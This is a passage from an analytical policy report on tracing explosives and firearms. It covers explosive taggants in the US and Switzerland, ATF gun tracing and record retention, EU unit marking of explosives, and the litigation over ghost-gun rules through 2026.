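The National Rifle Association (NRA) objected more narrowly to the tagging of black and smokeless powder. Hobbyists buy smokeless powder to load their own cartridges and black powder for muzzle-loading guns. Around 1980 they used about five million pounds of these powders a year, a tiny quantity next to industrial explosives. The NRA told the National Academies that it was worried about safety, cost, damage to firearms and whether tags would help the police.

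Exempting gunpowder would have been a large concession. Between 1991 and 1995, ATF counted 3,175 bombings and attempted bombings with black or smokeless powder, compared with 167 for dynamite, water gels and blasting agents combined. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned that a tagging programme that excluded gunpowder would be of relatively limited use, partly because criminals could easily switch to pipe bombs.

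There was a little evidence for the worry about firearms. In tests by Olin's Winchester division, one round performed noticeably worse when fired at −30 °C with four times the planned concentration of chips, while the others were acceptable. Truck-like vibration also separated chips from powder grains of a different size, which could leave too many chips in one cartridge. But some smokeless powders have long contained a few coloured grains so that buyers can recognise the brand. The National Research Council's *Black and Smokeless Powders* (1998) noted that these grains already work as simple taggants, and investigators told the study's committee that the grains help to identify the powder in a bomb. A foreign colour in the powder is therefore not an obstacle in itself, although nobody had used the 3M chip in manufacturing smokeless powder.

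Cost was a weak argument against taggants. Under the 1980 baseline, they would have raised the price of powder by just under 8 percent, and buyers had already spent hundreds of dollars on guns and loading equipment.

The objection that taggants would be of little use is partly right. A pipe bomb usually bursts before all its powder has burned, so investigators often recover intact grains. In most cases, the FBI and ATF laboratories can identify the type of smokeless powder from the grains' size, shape and chemistry. A taggant chip would help mainly by adding details such as the lot and the approximate date.

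The National Research Council described a hypothetical case. Without tags, investigators know the brand of explosive, but eight shops in the area have sold thousands of pounds of it. With a dated tag, they can narrow the search to 100 pounds sold by two shops, whose records list three buyers. One buyer has a motive, so a judge might grant a search warrant.

The example works only because the shops kept registers, and few did. Makers recorded how much powder they packed but not where each lot ended up. Federal law did not regulate retail sales of smokeless powder, or purchases of black powder below 50 pounds. Cap-sensitive explosives already had a custody record, and a taggant would have added a more durable code to it. Lawmakers would have had to create such a record for gunpowder, and it would have been a list of gun owners. The privacy argument against that list would have remained even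 if every compatibility test had gone well.

### Switzerland

Swiss law has required identification taggants in blasting explosives since July 1980. The requirement passed with very little opposition as a small part of a broader law responding to the terrorism of the 1970s. That law also introduced strict licensing, secure storage and compulsory training. The number of explosives retailers fell from almost 300 to fewer than 50.

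The Swiss law was easier to adopt than the American proposal for several reasons. Switzerland had three makers of high explosives and no mining industry. It produced 6 to 11 million pounds of tagged explosives a year, while the United States produced about five billion pounds of all explosives. The law also exempted military explosives and the products that had caused the most trouble in Washington, which were gunpowder for shooting and explosives that users mix at the blasting site.

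Even Switzerland's small explosives industry could not keep up a separate code for each batch. Makers found the system too cumbersome and often put the wrong chips in the product, so after two years the government settled for one code per maker, which changes every six months or every 300 metric tons. According to ATF, whose officials visited in 1996 and 1997, a single code can cover more than 50 products and as many as 300 buyers. Swiss police can always trace the tags to the maker and the period of manufacture, but not always to a distributor or the last buyer. ATF concluded that American investigators would need much more information than this.

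Supporters of taggants rely on the Swiss clearance figures for 1984 to 1994.

| | Bombings | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged explosive | 63 | 28 | 44% |
| No tag found | 191 | 31 | 16% |
| All | 254 | 59 | 23% |

The difference is large, but there are good reasons to doubt that the tags caused it. Swiss officials told ATF that cases with taggants led to prosecution more often, but that the taggants were not the cause. Christopher Ronay, president of the Institute of Makers of Explosives and a former head of the FBI's explosives unit, testified that nothing in the record showed what part, if any, the tags had played in the solved cases. NRA-ILA, the NRA's lobbying arm, reported his testimony in its 1999 statement *Taggants And Gun Powders*.

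The two groups of bombings also differ in how the bombers got their explosives. Someone who uses a commercial explosive has to buy or steal it, and Swiss law requires a licence to buy it, so police have other leads. Many of the untagged bombs were pipe bombs filled with sporting powder or fireworks mixtures, which anyone can obtain more discreetly.

Swiss investigators do not always look for chips, and when they find none, they assume that the explosive was untagged. Poorly searched scenes are therefore likely to be counted as "no tag", and such scenes presumably produce fewer arrests. Part of the gap between tagged and untagged cases could come from the quality of the investigation alone.

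Even if the tags deserve all the credit, the gain was about 18 solved bombings in about ten years. At the untagged rate of 16 percent, police would have solved about 10 of the 63 tagged cases instead of 28. Officials estimated that tags had served as evidence in about 15 prosecutions since 1980, roughly one a year. That is a modest return, though it may be worthwhile for a cheap programme in a small country.

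Swiss officials also believed that the law as a whole had deterred theft and bombing. Swiss thefts did drop sharply, but US thefts of high explosives and blasting agents also fell without tags, from 1,700 in 1976–80 to 481 in 1991–95. ATF attributed the US decline mainly to better security and compliance. The National Research Council reported that bombings had declined in neighbouring countries too, and that observers gave much of the credit to political changes. Three quarters of the Swiss bombings in the table involved no tagged explosive, so the tags may have pushed some bombers towards unmarked explosives, but nobody can say how many without comparable figures from before 1980.

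### After Oklahoma City

In 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress ordered the Treasury, which then included ATF, to study tagging explosives. The study excluded gunpowder. The law also allowed the Treasury to propose tagging rules if it found that tags were safe, would substantially help the police, would not impair the explosives or harm the environment, and were worth their cost. Later that year, the NRA backed an amendment that assigned a separate, independent study of gunpowder to the National Academies.

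ATF's 1997 progress report made no recommendation on legislation. An agreement between the parties to the Oklahoma City trial had prevented the agency from taking part in tests with more than 50 pounds of ammonium nitrate. This delayed its work on large bombs by about two years.

In May 1998 ATF joined a test in Israel in which a one-ton ANFO bomb containing one pound of the plastic chips destroyed a truck. High winds kept investigators away until the next day. They sifted about 50 pounds of debris and found nine readable chips, fewer than half the number Aerospace had wanted. They recovered none of the glass beads used as taggants in a second one-ton bomb. ATF decided it was too early to say whether the United States should have a tagging programme.

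The National Research Council gave firmer advice that year, recommending against compulsory tagging of high explosives for the time being because the likely benefits did not justify the cost. It called for research so that a tested taggant would be available if bombings worsened. It would support a mandate if more bombers began to use packaged, cap-sensitive explosives in attacks that killed, injured or did major damage, and if a taggant had by then met its technical criteria, including safety, survival of the blast, ease of recovery and freedom from contamination.

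The Council also suggested avoiding the cost of tagging ammonium nitrate by tagging the detonator and cap-sensitive booster needed to set it off. This might give the police almost as much information. However, according to the 1980 findings, the 3M chip reacted with a TNT booster and seemed unlikely to survive its explosion. The Council acknowledged that nobody had worked out when tags in a booster would survive a bomb of 1,000 pounds or more. A different taggant might solve both problems, but none of the alternatives had been tested enough.

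The National Research Council's separate study of gunpowder reached a similar conclusion. Bombs filled with black or smokeless powder were killing about ten people a year and injuring about a hundred, and the committee did not think this justified the expense of tags and new sales records. It would reconsider if such bombings became frequent and severe enough, tests showed a taggant to be safe and effective, and the benefits outweighed the costs.

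The committee found that nobody had fully tested a taggant in all types of powder, a gap that went back to the 1980 decision to stop funding the tests. It added that coloured grains and Switzerland's tagged blasting powder showed that some forms of tagging were technically feasible for some products. NRA-ILA welcomed the result but overstated it, reporting that the committee had found tagging "unfeasible".

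Both sets of conditions require research before a mandate, but that research was worth paying for only if someone expected a mandate. Few American bombs contained commercial explosives, so there was little pressure to begin. Proposals to regulate buyers made more progress. In 1996 the administration proposed a federal permit for every purchaser of explosives, and in 1998 it proposed an instant background check. ATF's study group recommended combining the two, and manufacturers already supported national licensing. The Safe Explosives Act of 2002 required anyone who acquires explosives to hold a federal licence or permit, but it did not require taggants.

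## Numbered items and custody records: firearms and European explosives

A licence to buy explosives shows only who may buy them. Tracing an item to its buyer requires a number on the item and a record of who received it at each sale. American gun law has worked this way since 1968, and the European Union has applied a stricter version to commercial explosives since 2013.

### Tracing one pistol

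Congress passed the Gun Control Act in October 1968, a few months after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. The Act requires makers and importers to put a serial number on each gun, and every licensed business that handles guns must record where each one came from and where it went. Retail buyers also put their name and address on a federal form, which the shop keeps. Federal law forbids ATF to turn these records into a register of owners, so the agency has to trace each gun through the records of private companies.

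Suppose police in Ohio find a foreign-made pistol under a car seat. An officer enters the make, model, calibre and serial number into eTrace, the web system through which more than 10,300 police agencies send requests to ATF. ATF asks the importer named on the pistol, whose books show a sale to a wholesaler in Kentucky. The wholesaler's books lead to a shop in Indiana, where the owner finds the form a man filled in when he bought the pistol in 2019. The trace ends with him, since ATF's *eTrace Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a trace as complete when it identifies the last known individual purchaser.

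ATF can do part of a trace without a telephone call. Many large makers, importers and wholesalers let it look up a serial number in their electronic records, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025). The records stay with the company, and ATF can search them only by serial number.

If the Indiana shop has closed for good, its owner had 30 days to send the records to ATF. ATF's proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) puts the archive of records from closed businesses at about 1.3 billion images, which nobody can search by a buyer's name. ATF used the archive to complete 46 percent of all the requests it received in 2022 and 2023.

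The man in Indiana may have parted with the pistol years ago and, as a private owner, left no record of it, but a licensed dealer must report a theft to ATF within 48 hours. Between 2019 and 2023 police also recovered and traced 25,414 guns that a police force or other public agency had once owned or held as evidence. Thieves had taken some, and agencies had lawfully sold others. Ten states require police to sell guns they no longer need.

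ATF's proposed rule would do little to close the gap in custody records left by private sales. Private individuals can already ask a dealer to run a background check on the buyer, and ATF wants more people to do so. But the rule would let the dealer destroy the form after 90 days, because ATF argues that people worried about privacy might otherwise skip the check. The check could still stop a sale to someone barred from owning a gun, but once the form was destroyed, investigators could not use it to trace the gun.

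### What the trace figures show

ATF received 654,879 trace requests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*, and completed 477,401 successful traces, according to its proposed rule. That is a success rate of about 73 percent, compared with the 79.8 percent ATF reported for guns recovered in 2023. The 2023 rate is probably higher partly because it excludes duplicate requests, guns from buyback programmes and guns recovered abroad.

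ATF also measures the time between a gun's last known sale by a licensed business and its recovery by police. The median was 4.2 years in 2017, 2.1 years in 2021 and 2.9 years in 2023. For guns traced in 2022 and 2023, the median was 2.3 years for pistols and 8.8 years for revolvers. ATF treats anything under three years as a possible sign of trafficking, and 49 percent of the guns recovered in 2023 were in that range. Ordinary sales also affect the measure, however. ATF's minimum estimate of sales by licensed dealers rose from 12.4 million guns in 2019 to 20.5 million in 2020, so by 2021 there were many more new guns that people could misuse.

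ATF used the same dates to examine whether theft supplies most crime guns. It reasoned that burglars take whatever guns they find, so stolen guns should be about as old as guns in general. It compared the sale dates of 410,676 traced guns, all recovered by police in 2023 and sold by dealers within the previous 20 years, with the dates of all dealer sales from 2003 to 2022. Guns sold in 2022 made up 6.7 percent of the sales but 22.0 percent of the recovered guns. ATF concluded that the diversion of guns that were not stolen is an important source of crime guns. A common method is the straw purchase, in which one person buys a gun for someone else who can't or won't buy it openly.

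This is not an estimate of how many crime guns were stolen. Some thieves take guns from shops or cars, where newer guns may be more common, and some people use their own new guns in crimes. The analysis also covers only successful traces, and recently sold guns are easier to trace because fewer of their records have gone missing. These effects would all make recovered guns look newer, and could account for some of the threefold difference, though perhaps not all of it.

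A group of traces is more useful for finding traffickers than a single trace, because several guns may lead back to the same buyer or shop. Dealers must also tell ATF when someone buys two or more handguns within five business days, and 9.5 percent of the guns traced to a purchaser in 2023 came from such multiple sales. In September 2023 a dealer in the Atlanta area reported young men buying military-style guns in bulk with cash. ATF found other shops and straw purchasers, and uncovered a group smuggling guns to Mexican cartels. It traced about 116 guns during the investigation, and the traces showed how far the group's purchases extended. Prosecutors charged nine people.

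A trace can help even when police already know who fired the gun. After a shooter killed six people at a Nashville school in March 2023, ATF traced the guns to the shops that had sold them. That morning, agents watched the shops' security footage and concluded that the shooter had acted alone, so police could stop looking for accomplices.

Cases that ATF chose to publicise can't show how often tracing helps or how much crime it prevents. The duty to number guns and keep records took effect nationwide in 1968, so researchers have no states without the system to use as a comparison. ATF's figures are better evidence of how often criminals remove the number and how many traces depend on old records.

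### Removed serial numbers

Between 2017 and 2021, 2.5 percent of traces failed because the serial number was partial or obliterated, which amounts to about 48,000 guns. The true share of crime guns with damaged numbers is probably higher, since police have less reason to request a trace when they have no number to submit.

Laboratories can sometimes recover a serial number that has been filed off a gun. Stamping a number into steel compresses the metal beneath it, and the compressed metal can remain after the visible digits are gone. Polishing the surface and applying acid can make the digits reappear, because acid eats into compressed metal at a different rate. ATF runs a programme to identify guns with altered or destroyed numbers. Federal law makes it a crime to possess such a gun, although defendants have challenged that law in court.

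A failure rate of 2.5 percent seems low for a mark that a thief can file down. The rate is probably low because police usually find a traced gun with someone other than its recorded buyer, and the number does not lead to that person. Straw purchasers and traffickers have much more to fear from tracing. Someone who buys ten pistols to resell to criminals has a strong reason to remove the numbers, and tracing is best suited to catching such buyers.

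### How long the records stay useful

The rule on how long gun dealers must keep records has changed twice. Until 1985 they had to keep them for as long as they stayed in business. ATF then let dealers destroy records after 20 years, because it seldom needed older ones. In 2022 it restored permanent retention, citing cheaper electronic storage and the durability of guns. In May 2026 it proposed a limit of 20 or 30 years, which for the first time would also apply to its own archive of records from closed businesses. ATF's reasons were the cost to about 129,000 licensees, the declining use of old records, and public concern that the archive might become a register of owners.

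Its case for declining use relies on percentages. The figures below come from ATF.

| Fiscal year | Successful traces | Traces that used a record over 20 years old | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 210,312 | about 57,000 | 27% |
| 2019 | 308,660 | about 55,000 | 18% |
| 2024 | 464,325 | about 50,000 | 11% |
| 2025 | 477,401 | about 51,000 | 11% |

The share fell mostly because the total more than doubled. Parsons (2026) points out in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, an article for the gun-control group Everytown, that the number of traces that depend on old records has hardly changed.

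ATF also argues that the earlier 20-year limit did little damage. In fiscal year 2021, the last full year before the change, dealers reported having destroyed the record in only 1,349 traces, or 0.26 percent of the total. But ATF was then keeping the records of closed businesses indefinitely, and nearly all of the roughly 51,000 traces in 2025 that used a record over 20 years old drew on that archive. Experience under the earlier limit is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if ATF began to empty the archive as well.

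Parsons warns that the proposal could hinder about 50,000 traces a year, but that number is better treated as a ceiling because ATF would count the 20 years from the day it received a closed shop's records. If a shop sold a gun in 1996 and closed in 2016, ATF would keep the record until 2036. The actual loss would depend on how long ago the shops closed. ATF also notes that an old gun has more often changed hands privately, so a trace to its first buyer is less likely to reach the person who used it. That makes each trace less valuable, but the number of traces hindered could still be large.

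The choice between a 20-year and a 30-year limit affects about twice as many traces as ATF states. ATF writes that a 30-year limit would have allowed almost 10,000 additional traces in 2024, but its table shows 49,920 traces that used records over 20 years old and 29,377 that used records over 30 years old, a difference of 20,543.

Records can also be wrong. In the 2025 fiscal year ATF inspected 8,472 gun businesses and found no violations at 54 percent of them, but it cited 40,763 failures to keep an accurate, complete and timely record of guns received and passed on. There are about 73,000 licensed dealers, pawnbrokers and gunmakers, so at that pace ATF would inspect each one about once in nine years. Explosives businesses did better. There are fewer than 9,000 holders of explosives licences and permits, and ATF found no violations in 83 percent of its 3,304 inspections of them. A small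 trade is easier to supervise, and frequent visits probably encourage careful bookkeeping.

### Tracing across borders

Police who find a foreign-made gun need foreign records to trace it. Two UN agreements are meant to make those records available. The General Assembly adopted one of them, the Firearms Protocol, in May 2001, and it took effect in July 2005. It binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States has not. Members must require a mark on each gun that shows its maker, country of manufacture and serial number, or an equivalent code. They must also require a simple import mark, make it a crime to remove or falsify marks, and keep records for at least ten years. The Protocol does not cover sales from one government to another.

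The International Tracing Instrument of December 2005 also covers military weapons. It applies to all UN members, but it is a political commitment, not a treaty. Governments are asked to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records, including import and export records, for at least 20, and to answer one another's trace requests.

An import mark lets investigators go straight to the government that imported a firearm. If peacekeepers found a rifle without one in a militia's hands, investigators would first have to consult the manufacturing country's export records, which might show that it sold the rifle to a neighbouring country's army in 1998. They would then ask that army's government which unit received the rifle and whether anyone reported it missing. Either way, the trace fails if the importing government discarded its records after 20 years, and military rifles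 often remain in use for much longer.

Evidence on how well states carry out these agreements is thin and, like the problems UNIDIR listed, mostly discouraging. Nobody inspects national records, and governments may withhold answers to tracing requests to protect national security or confidential information. Much of what the UN knows comes from states' own reports. One outside indicator is access to eTrace, the American tracing system, which matters because the United States makes so many of the world's civilian guns. ATF says agencies in 52 countries use it, about a quarter of the UN's members, though other countries may send requests by other routes.

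### A number on every cartridge

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. The bombers had used dynamite stolen from a mine in northern Spain. *Identification and Traceability of Explosives*, the British Health and Safety Executive's guidance for inspectors, gives the attack as the reason for new European rules. An EU law of 1993 already required explosives companies to have a system for tracking their products. *Commission Directive 2008/43/EC* (2008) specified what that system had to contain.

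Makers and importers must put a unique code on each explosive item and on its smallest package. The code contains the maker's name, two letters for the country, three digits for the factory, and a product code that the maker designs. A barcode or similar symbol repeats it for scanners. The European code is a unit mark, different for every cartridge, whereas the date-and-shift codes on American cartridges are lot marks.

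The label on a stick of dynamite from a French factory might begin with FR002, which FEEM (2009), the Federation of European Explosives Manufacturers, gives as an example code for the second registered site in France. The factory enters the stick's number in its database, packs it in a case with its own label, and ships the case to a distributor with an electronic list of the contents. Nobody has to scan every item at every stop, because the label on a case or pallet can identify everything inside. FEEM gives the example of a pallet that holds 100 boxes of 100 detonators, or 10,000 in all.

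The distributor records the arrival of the case and its sale to a quarry. The quarry records where it stores the stick and, on the day of the blast, that its workers used it. Each company must keep its records for ten years, and the authorities must be able to use them to find out who holds an explosive at any time. In Britain, a company that closes must hand its records to the regulator for the rest of the ten years.

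Suppose a thief takes the stick from the quarry's store and police find it in a garage. The first five characters identify the French factory, whose database leads police to the distributor and then to the quarry. According to FEEM, investigators can follow the item to the point where the record ends if the label is still attached. Unlike a gun trace, this trace includes the user's own records. The quarry should be able to say when it last saw the stick, so police can work out roughly when and where it disappeared.

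The directive does not apply to ammunition, fuses, or explosives that a truck pumps straight into the blast hole. Plain detonators and boosters that are too small for a full code carry only the country and factory. The full code goes on a sealed package, so a loose detonator of this kind has no unit mark. A 2012 amendment required the Commission to review by the end of 2020 whether better technology had made the exemption for small items unnecessary.

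### Why the label went on the outside

The directive does not discuss taggants or explain why Europe chose labels instead. Its stated purpose is to prevent misuse and theft and to help police trace lost or stolen explosives. A label is enough for that purpose, because a stolen cartridge still has its wrapper if police recover it before anyone uses it. The Madrid bombings may also have drawn attention to theft, since the dynamite came from a lawful mine.

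Labels also avoid most of the objections that American makers had raised against taggants. A printed code never touches the explosive mixture, so no one has to test whether they react, and it leaves no plastic chips in the rock. It costs much less to vary. A printer can put a new number on every stick, whereas Swiss factories had failed to keep a separate taggant for each batch.

European industry seems to have treated the directive mainly as a logistics problem. FEEM wrote a common code format so that a quarry with several suppliers would not need a separate database for each. Its members added optional fields, such as the production date and the weight of explosive, because they expected the system to help with counting stock, isolating faulty products and complying with storage licences. These benefits gave companies a reason to keep good records even if no crime occurred, whereas taggants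 had offered American makers no comparable benefits.

The rules were harder on users, who had to buy equipment and record their own consumption. The trade magazine Aggregates Business reported that quarry companies and other users needed a working record system by 2015 to continue production. An industry task force led by UEPG, the European association of quarry companies, prepared guidance for the whole supply chain and leaflets in nine languages. The Commission had also softened the rules in 2012 by postponing marking to April 2013 and record-keeping to April 2015, exempting safety fuses and some other items, and clarifying the requirements for very small ones.

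### What the blast destroys

An explosion usually destroys the label, as it does the wrapper of an American cartridge. The European system therefore helps most when police find explosives before a bombing or when a device fails. Police in Madrid recovered one bomb that had not gone off. If a bomb explodes, investigators have to search the records for missing stock instead. If they can identify the type of explosive from chemical residue, they can ask which companies in the region have lost some of it. That may produce a short list of thefts, but it can't show which theft supplied the bomb.

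This method works only if companies notice and report their losses. HSE tells its inspectors to note the marks on up to three items during a visit and check that the records for them are in order, which tests whether a company follows the rules but would often miss a small theft. The last entry, which records an explosive's use, is the hardest to verify. A quarry worker who loads 45 sticks into the rock and records 50 has five sticks that the database lists as used. The blast has destroyed the evidence that could contradict him. Police who later found one of the five with its label attached could trace it to the quarry, but the missing sticks would never appear in a search for lost stock.

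## Goods made without a mark: ghost guns

A traceability mandate requires licensed factories to number the guns and explosives they make, but some goods reach users by other routes. The unmarked supply of a good is the stock that carries no mark because it is old, home-made, imported, exempt or altered. It includes home-made bombs and the military plastic explosives that states may keep for fifteen years. Ghost guns, which people assemble at home without serial numbers, show that an unmarked supply can grow decades after a mandate has become routine.

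### How a small unmarked supply does damage

A supply of unmarked goods can badly weaken a mandate without much changing the overall share of marked goods. As an invented example, suppose criminals use 1,000 guns in a year. Of these, 900 belong to people who use whatever gun they can get, and 100 to people who plan to avoid a trace, such as traffickers. Then a website begins to sell unmarked guns.

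| Who uses the gun | Guns used | Marked, before the website | Marked, after the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use whatever they can get | 900 | 882 | 882 |
| People who plan to avoid a trace | 100 | 95 | 40 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 977 | 922 |

The overall share of marked guns falls only from 98 to 92 percent, and every licensed factory may still be obeying the law. Among the planners, however, the share falls from 95 to 40 percent. Tracing therefore loses most of its value against traffickers and straw purchasers, the people it is best at catching.

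### What the law counted as a firearm

The 1968 Gun Control Act requires serial numbers on firearms, so its reach depends on the definition of "firearm." According to *Supreme Court Decides Bondi, Attorney General, et al. v. Vanderstok, et al* (2025), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the definition includes any weapon that fires by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily" be converted to do so. It also includes the weapon's frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism.

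ATF traditionally took "frame or receiver" to mean a finished, working part. A company could therefore stop just short of finishing a frame and sell it without a licence, a serial number, a background check or a record of the buyer. Sellers called these parts "80 percent" frames. *Garland v. VanDerStok*, a briefing for the American Constitution Society (Langholz, 2025), says some companies packed them in kits with the rest of the gun, which buyers could assemble within minutes using common hand tools. Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit took about 20 minutes. Federal law did not require people who built guns for their own use to add serial numbers, so the finished gun could lawfully remain unmarked.

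Printed guns escaped the rules for a different reason. Someone who downloads a design file and 3D-prints a frame doesn't buy one, so there is no sale for the law to regulate.

When police recover a ghost gun, they have no serial number to enter into eTrace and usually no importer or dealer to ask. According to federal figures in Ammoland News' *ATF to Keep Biden Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place* (2026), an article on a gun-rights news site, police recovered roughly 1,600 ghost guns in 2017 and over 19,000 in 2021, a twelvefold increase. ATF received an average of about 385,000 trace requests a year over that period, so 19,000 would be about 5 percent of a typical year's total.

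The count is imprecise. Ammoland News points out that it includes guns with obliterated serial numbers, some of which came from ordinary factories. It may also miss many ghost guns, because police have little reason to submit a gun with no serial number for tracing. Some of the growth may reflect police learning to recognise and report ghost guns. Rising demand for guns in general explains little of it, since dealers' sales grew by only about two thirds between 2019 and 2020.

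### The 2022 rule

In April 2022, ATF changed its interpretation of what counts as a firearm. Its new rule, which took effect that August, includes partly complete frames or receivers that a buyer can readily finish, and kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun. Whether a buyer can do so readily depends on the time, tools and expertise the work takes, and on whether the seller supplies instructions or jigs, which hold or position a part during the work. Companies that make or sell these products must obtain a licence, put serial numbers on them, run background checks and keep records.

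The rule extends the existing custody record to a new group of sellers. If police recover a gun built from a numbered kit, they can trace it to the first buyer, as they would any other marked gun. The rule does not help trace a gun that someone prints or machines from raw material, because no licensed business sold the frame.

Gun owners and kit makers sued, arguing that ATF had gone beyond the 1968 Act. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, struck the rule down nationwide, and the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, largely agreed. In March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that words such as "weapon" and "frame" name objects that people make for a purpose, and that they can cover an unfinished object when its purpose is clear, just as people call a hull in a shipyard a boat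 before it can float.

The ruling was narrow. The challengers had argued that the rule conflicted with the Act on its face, meaning in all its applications, so the Court had to decide only whether some applications were lawful. Gorsuch wrote, as quoted in the ABA Journal, that the Act "embraces, and thus permits ATF to regulate, some weapon parts kits". Makers could still argue that a particular product was too incomplete for the Act to cover. The Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* notes that kits requiring extra expertise or special tools may fall outside ATF's power. The Court did not consider whether the rule was constitutional.

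### The rule in late 2026

The Trump administration has both defended the rule in court and promised to revise it. In early April 2026 it asked for a pause in two lawsuits over the rule while it drafted a replacement, then told the plaintiffs it would keep the existing rule, and within days changed its mind again. According to anonymous sources in Ammoland News' *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026), the revised version would still cover polymer frames like Polymer80's but would again let companies sell some metal products without serial numbers. But according to ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, dated May 2026, the agency was still reviewing the rule and would publish a proposal if it found that changes were needed.

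On 17 August 2026 O'Connor ruled against the rule again, this time finding that it violated the Second Amendment right to bear arms and was too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment (Reuters, *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules*, 2026). He wrote that making one's own guns was common when the United States was founded. His order protects only Defense Distributed, a Texas company that sells kits and publishes design files, and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. It covers only some of the company's products. NRA-ILA called the win "narrow but important". The rule stayed in force for everyone else.

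Four days later another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, dismissed a case from the opposite side, brought by California and the gun-control group Giffords. They had complained that ATF treated unfinished receivers for AR-15-type rifles as firearms only if the seller included tools or jigs, although customers could buy those separately. *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the judges found neither plaintiff had shown that the policy harmed it. They did not decide whether ATF was right, so unfinished receivers sold without tools or jigs are still not treated as firearms.

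In late August the administration was still considering whether to appeal O'Connor's ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026). An appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, which has since become less favourable to the government. In November the court held in *United States of America v. Jeremiah Micah Deare* (2026) that the Second Amendment's text covers gun sales, and sent a challenge to the licensing and record-keeping rules for dealers back to the trial court. If that challenge succeeded, it would threaten the custody record for every new gun, including those from ordinary factories.

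### Has the rule reduced recoveries?

The federal figures above end in 2021, the year before the rule took effect, so they cannot show whether it worked. Later totals would also be hard to interpret, because the rule did not remove the unmarked guns that people had already built. Ordinary crime guns recovered in 2023 had been sold by a dealer a median of 2.9 years earlier. If police recover ghost guns after a similar delay, they would still have been finding many from before the rule in 2025, and recoveries could keep rising for a time even if sales of unmarked kits had stopped completely.

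The evidence on sellers is more direct. Polymer80 had gone out of business by April 2026, and Ammoland News describes small companies struggling with the cost of engraving equipment and records. But nobody can attribute Polymer80's closure to the federal rule alone, because around the same time some states had passed their own laws on unmarked guns, cities had sued kit sellers, and the general boom in gun sales had ended. Comparing states with and without their own laws could help isolate the effect of those laws, but it would be less useful for measuring the effect of the federal rule, which applied everywhere at once.

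Law-abiding hobbyists probably assemble most ghost guns, as critics of the rule argue, just as law-abiding people probably own most guns in general. But this doesn't show that the rule is useless. The Gun Control Act already requires serial numbers on millions of guns that nobody will ever use in a crime, because no one can tell at the factory which ones will be.

### Parts, printers and files

States have gone further than the federal government. In 2026 Virginia's governor signed a ban on ghost guns that, according to Ammoland News, has no exception for guns people already own. Such a ban covers existing guns, which the federal rule left alone, but police will find it hard to enforce against guns that appear in no record.

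California regulates the things a home builder has to obtain. According to the California Department of Justice's *New and Amended Firearms/Weapons Laws* (2026), a bulletin for police and dealers, Californians may now buy gun barrels only in person from a licensed dealer, with some exceptions. From July 2027 the dealer must also check whether the buyer may own a gun and send a record of the sale to the state. Barrels may have no serial number, so these records could not link a recovered barrel to one sale, but they would show who had been buying barrels in quantity.

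The drafters also seem to have learned from the 80 percent frame. NSSF's *California Compliance Update*, a notice from the gun industry's trade association, explains that the law covers an unfinished barrel if a buyer can readily complete it or if the seller markets it as something that will become a barrel. A company therefore can't avoid the law just by leaving more work for the customer.

Another California law, AB 1263, covers kits and tools for making guns, and 3D printers and milling machines that companies sell or design for that purpose. Sellers must warn buyers about illegal gunmaking and check their age and identity, and couriers must check identification again on delivery. The law doesn't cover ordinary printers, presumably because most people use them for other things. This leaves a large gap, because someone who plans to print gun parts can buy an ordinary printer without telling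 the seller.

New York has tried to close that gap with a law on printer software that blocks gun parts. All3DP's *What This Week's Texas Ruling Means*, an article on a 3D-printing news site, points out that it is difficult for such software to apply legal categories that the courts are still disputing. A court might also ask whether a state may use technology to stop people from making guns at home. Even if the law survives and the software works, the printers people already own would probably lack it, so New York would have to deal with printers without it as well as unmarked guns.

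Publishers of gun design files argue that the files are information and that the First Amendment protects their publication, much as it protects a printed manual. A state can reply that a file which directs a machine to produce a gun part works more like a tool than a book. New Jersey restricts such files, and Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged its law. Ammoland News' *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026) reports that in February an appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal of all their constitutional claims. In August, the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

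California's AB 1263 relies on civil lawsuits. The state already barred the distribution of gun-making code to people without a manufacturer's licence, and the new law allows anyone harmed in California to sue over a violation. It also presumes that people who run a website have broken the rule if the site offers such code and encourages visitors to use it, and they bear the burden of rebutting that presumption. Because the presumption requires encouragement, it doesn't cover a site that merely hosts files of every kind. But this also makes liability depend partly on what a site's owners say, which gives them another free-speech argument.

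### Is marking pointless if people can make their own?

The history of ghost guns supports opponents of marking less than it might seem to. They argue that anyone determined to have an unmarked gun can make one, so serial numbers burden only honest buyers. But skilled people could make guns at home long before 2017, as O'Connor's account of early America shows, and if that ability were enough to defeat a mandate, the mandate would have failed decades ago. Recoveries of ghost guns instead rose sharply while companies were selling nearly finished guns, which left buyers little skilled work to do.

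That timing doesn't prove that kits caused the whole increase, but it fits the fact that few people have the skill and equipment to make a gun, while anyone with a credit card could buy a kit. A law can do little about a machinist in a garage, but it can be enforced against a company that advertises, takes payments and ships parcels. In the invented example, kits left 60 of the 100 planners with unmarked guns. Suppose ten of those 60 had the skill to build their own, and another five could have obtained an unmarked gun some other way, as before. A rule that ended sales of unmarked kits would then bring the number with marked guns back up from 40 to 85.

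A skilled maker can also sell guns to people who lack the skill to make them. Doing so without a licence is illegal, but it would make the unmarked supply larger than expected from the number of makers. Still, each gun takes time to make, and anyone who sells many needs customers, any of whom may talk to the police.

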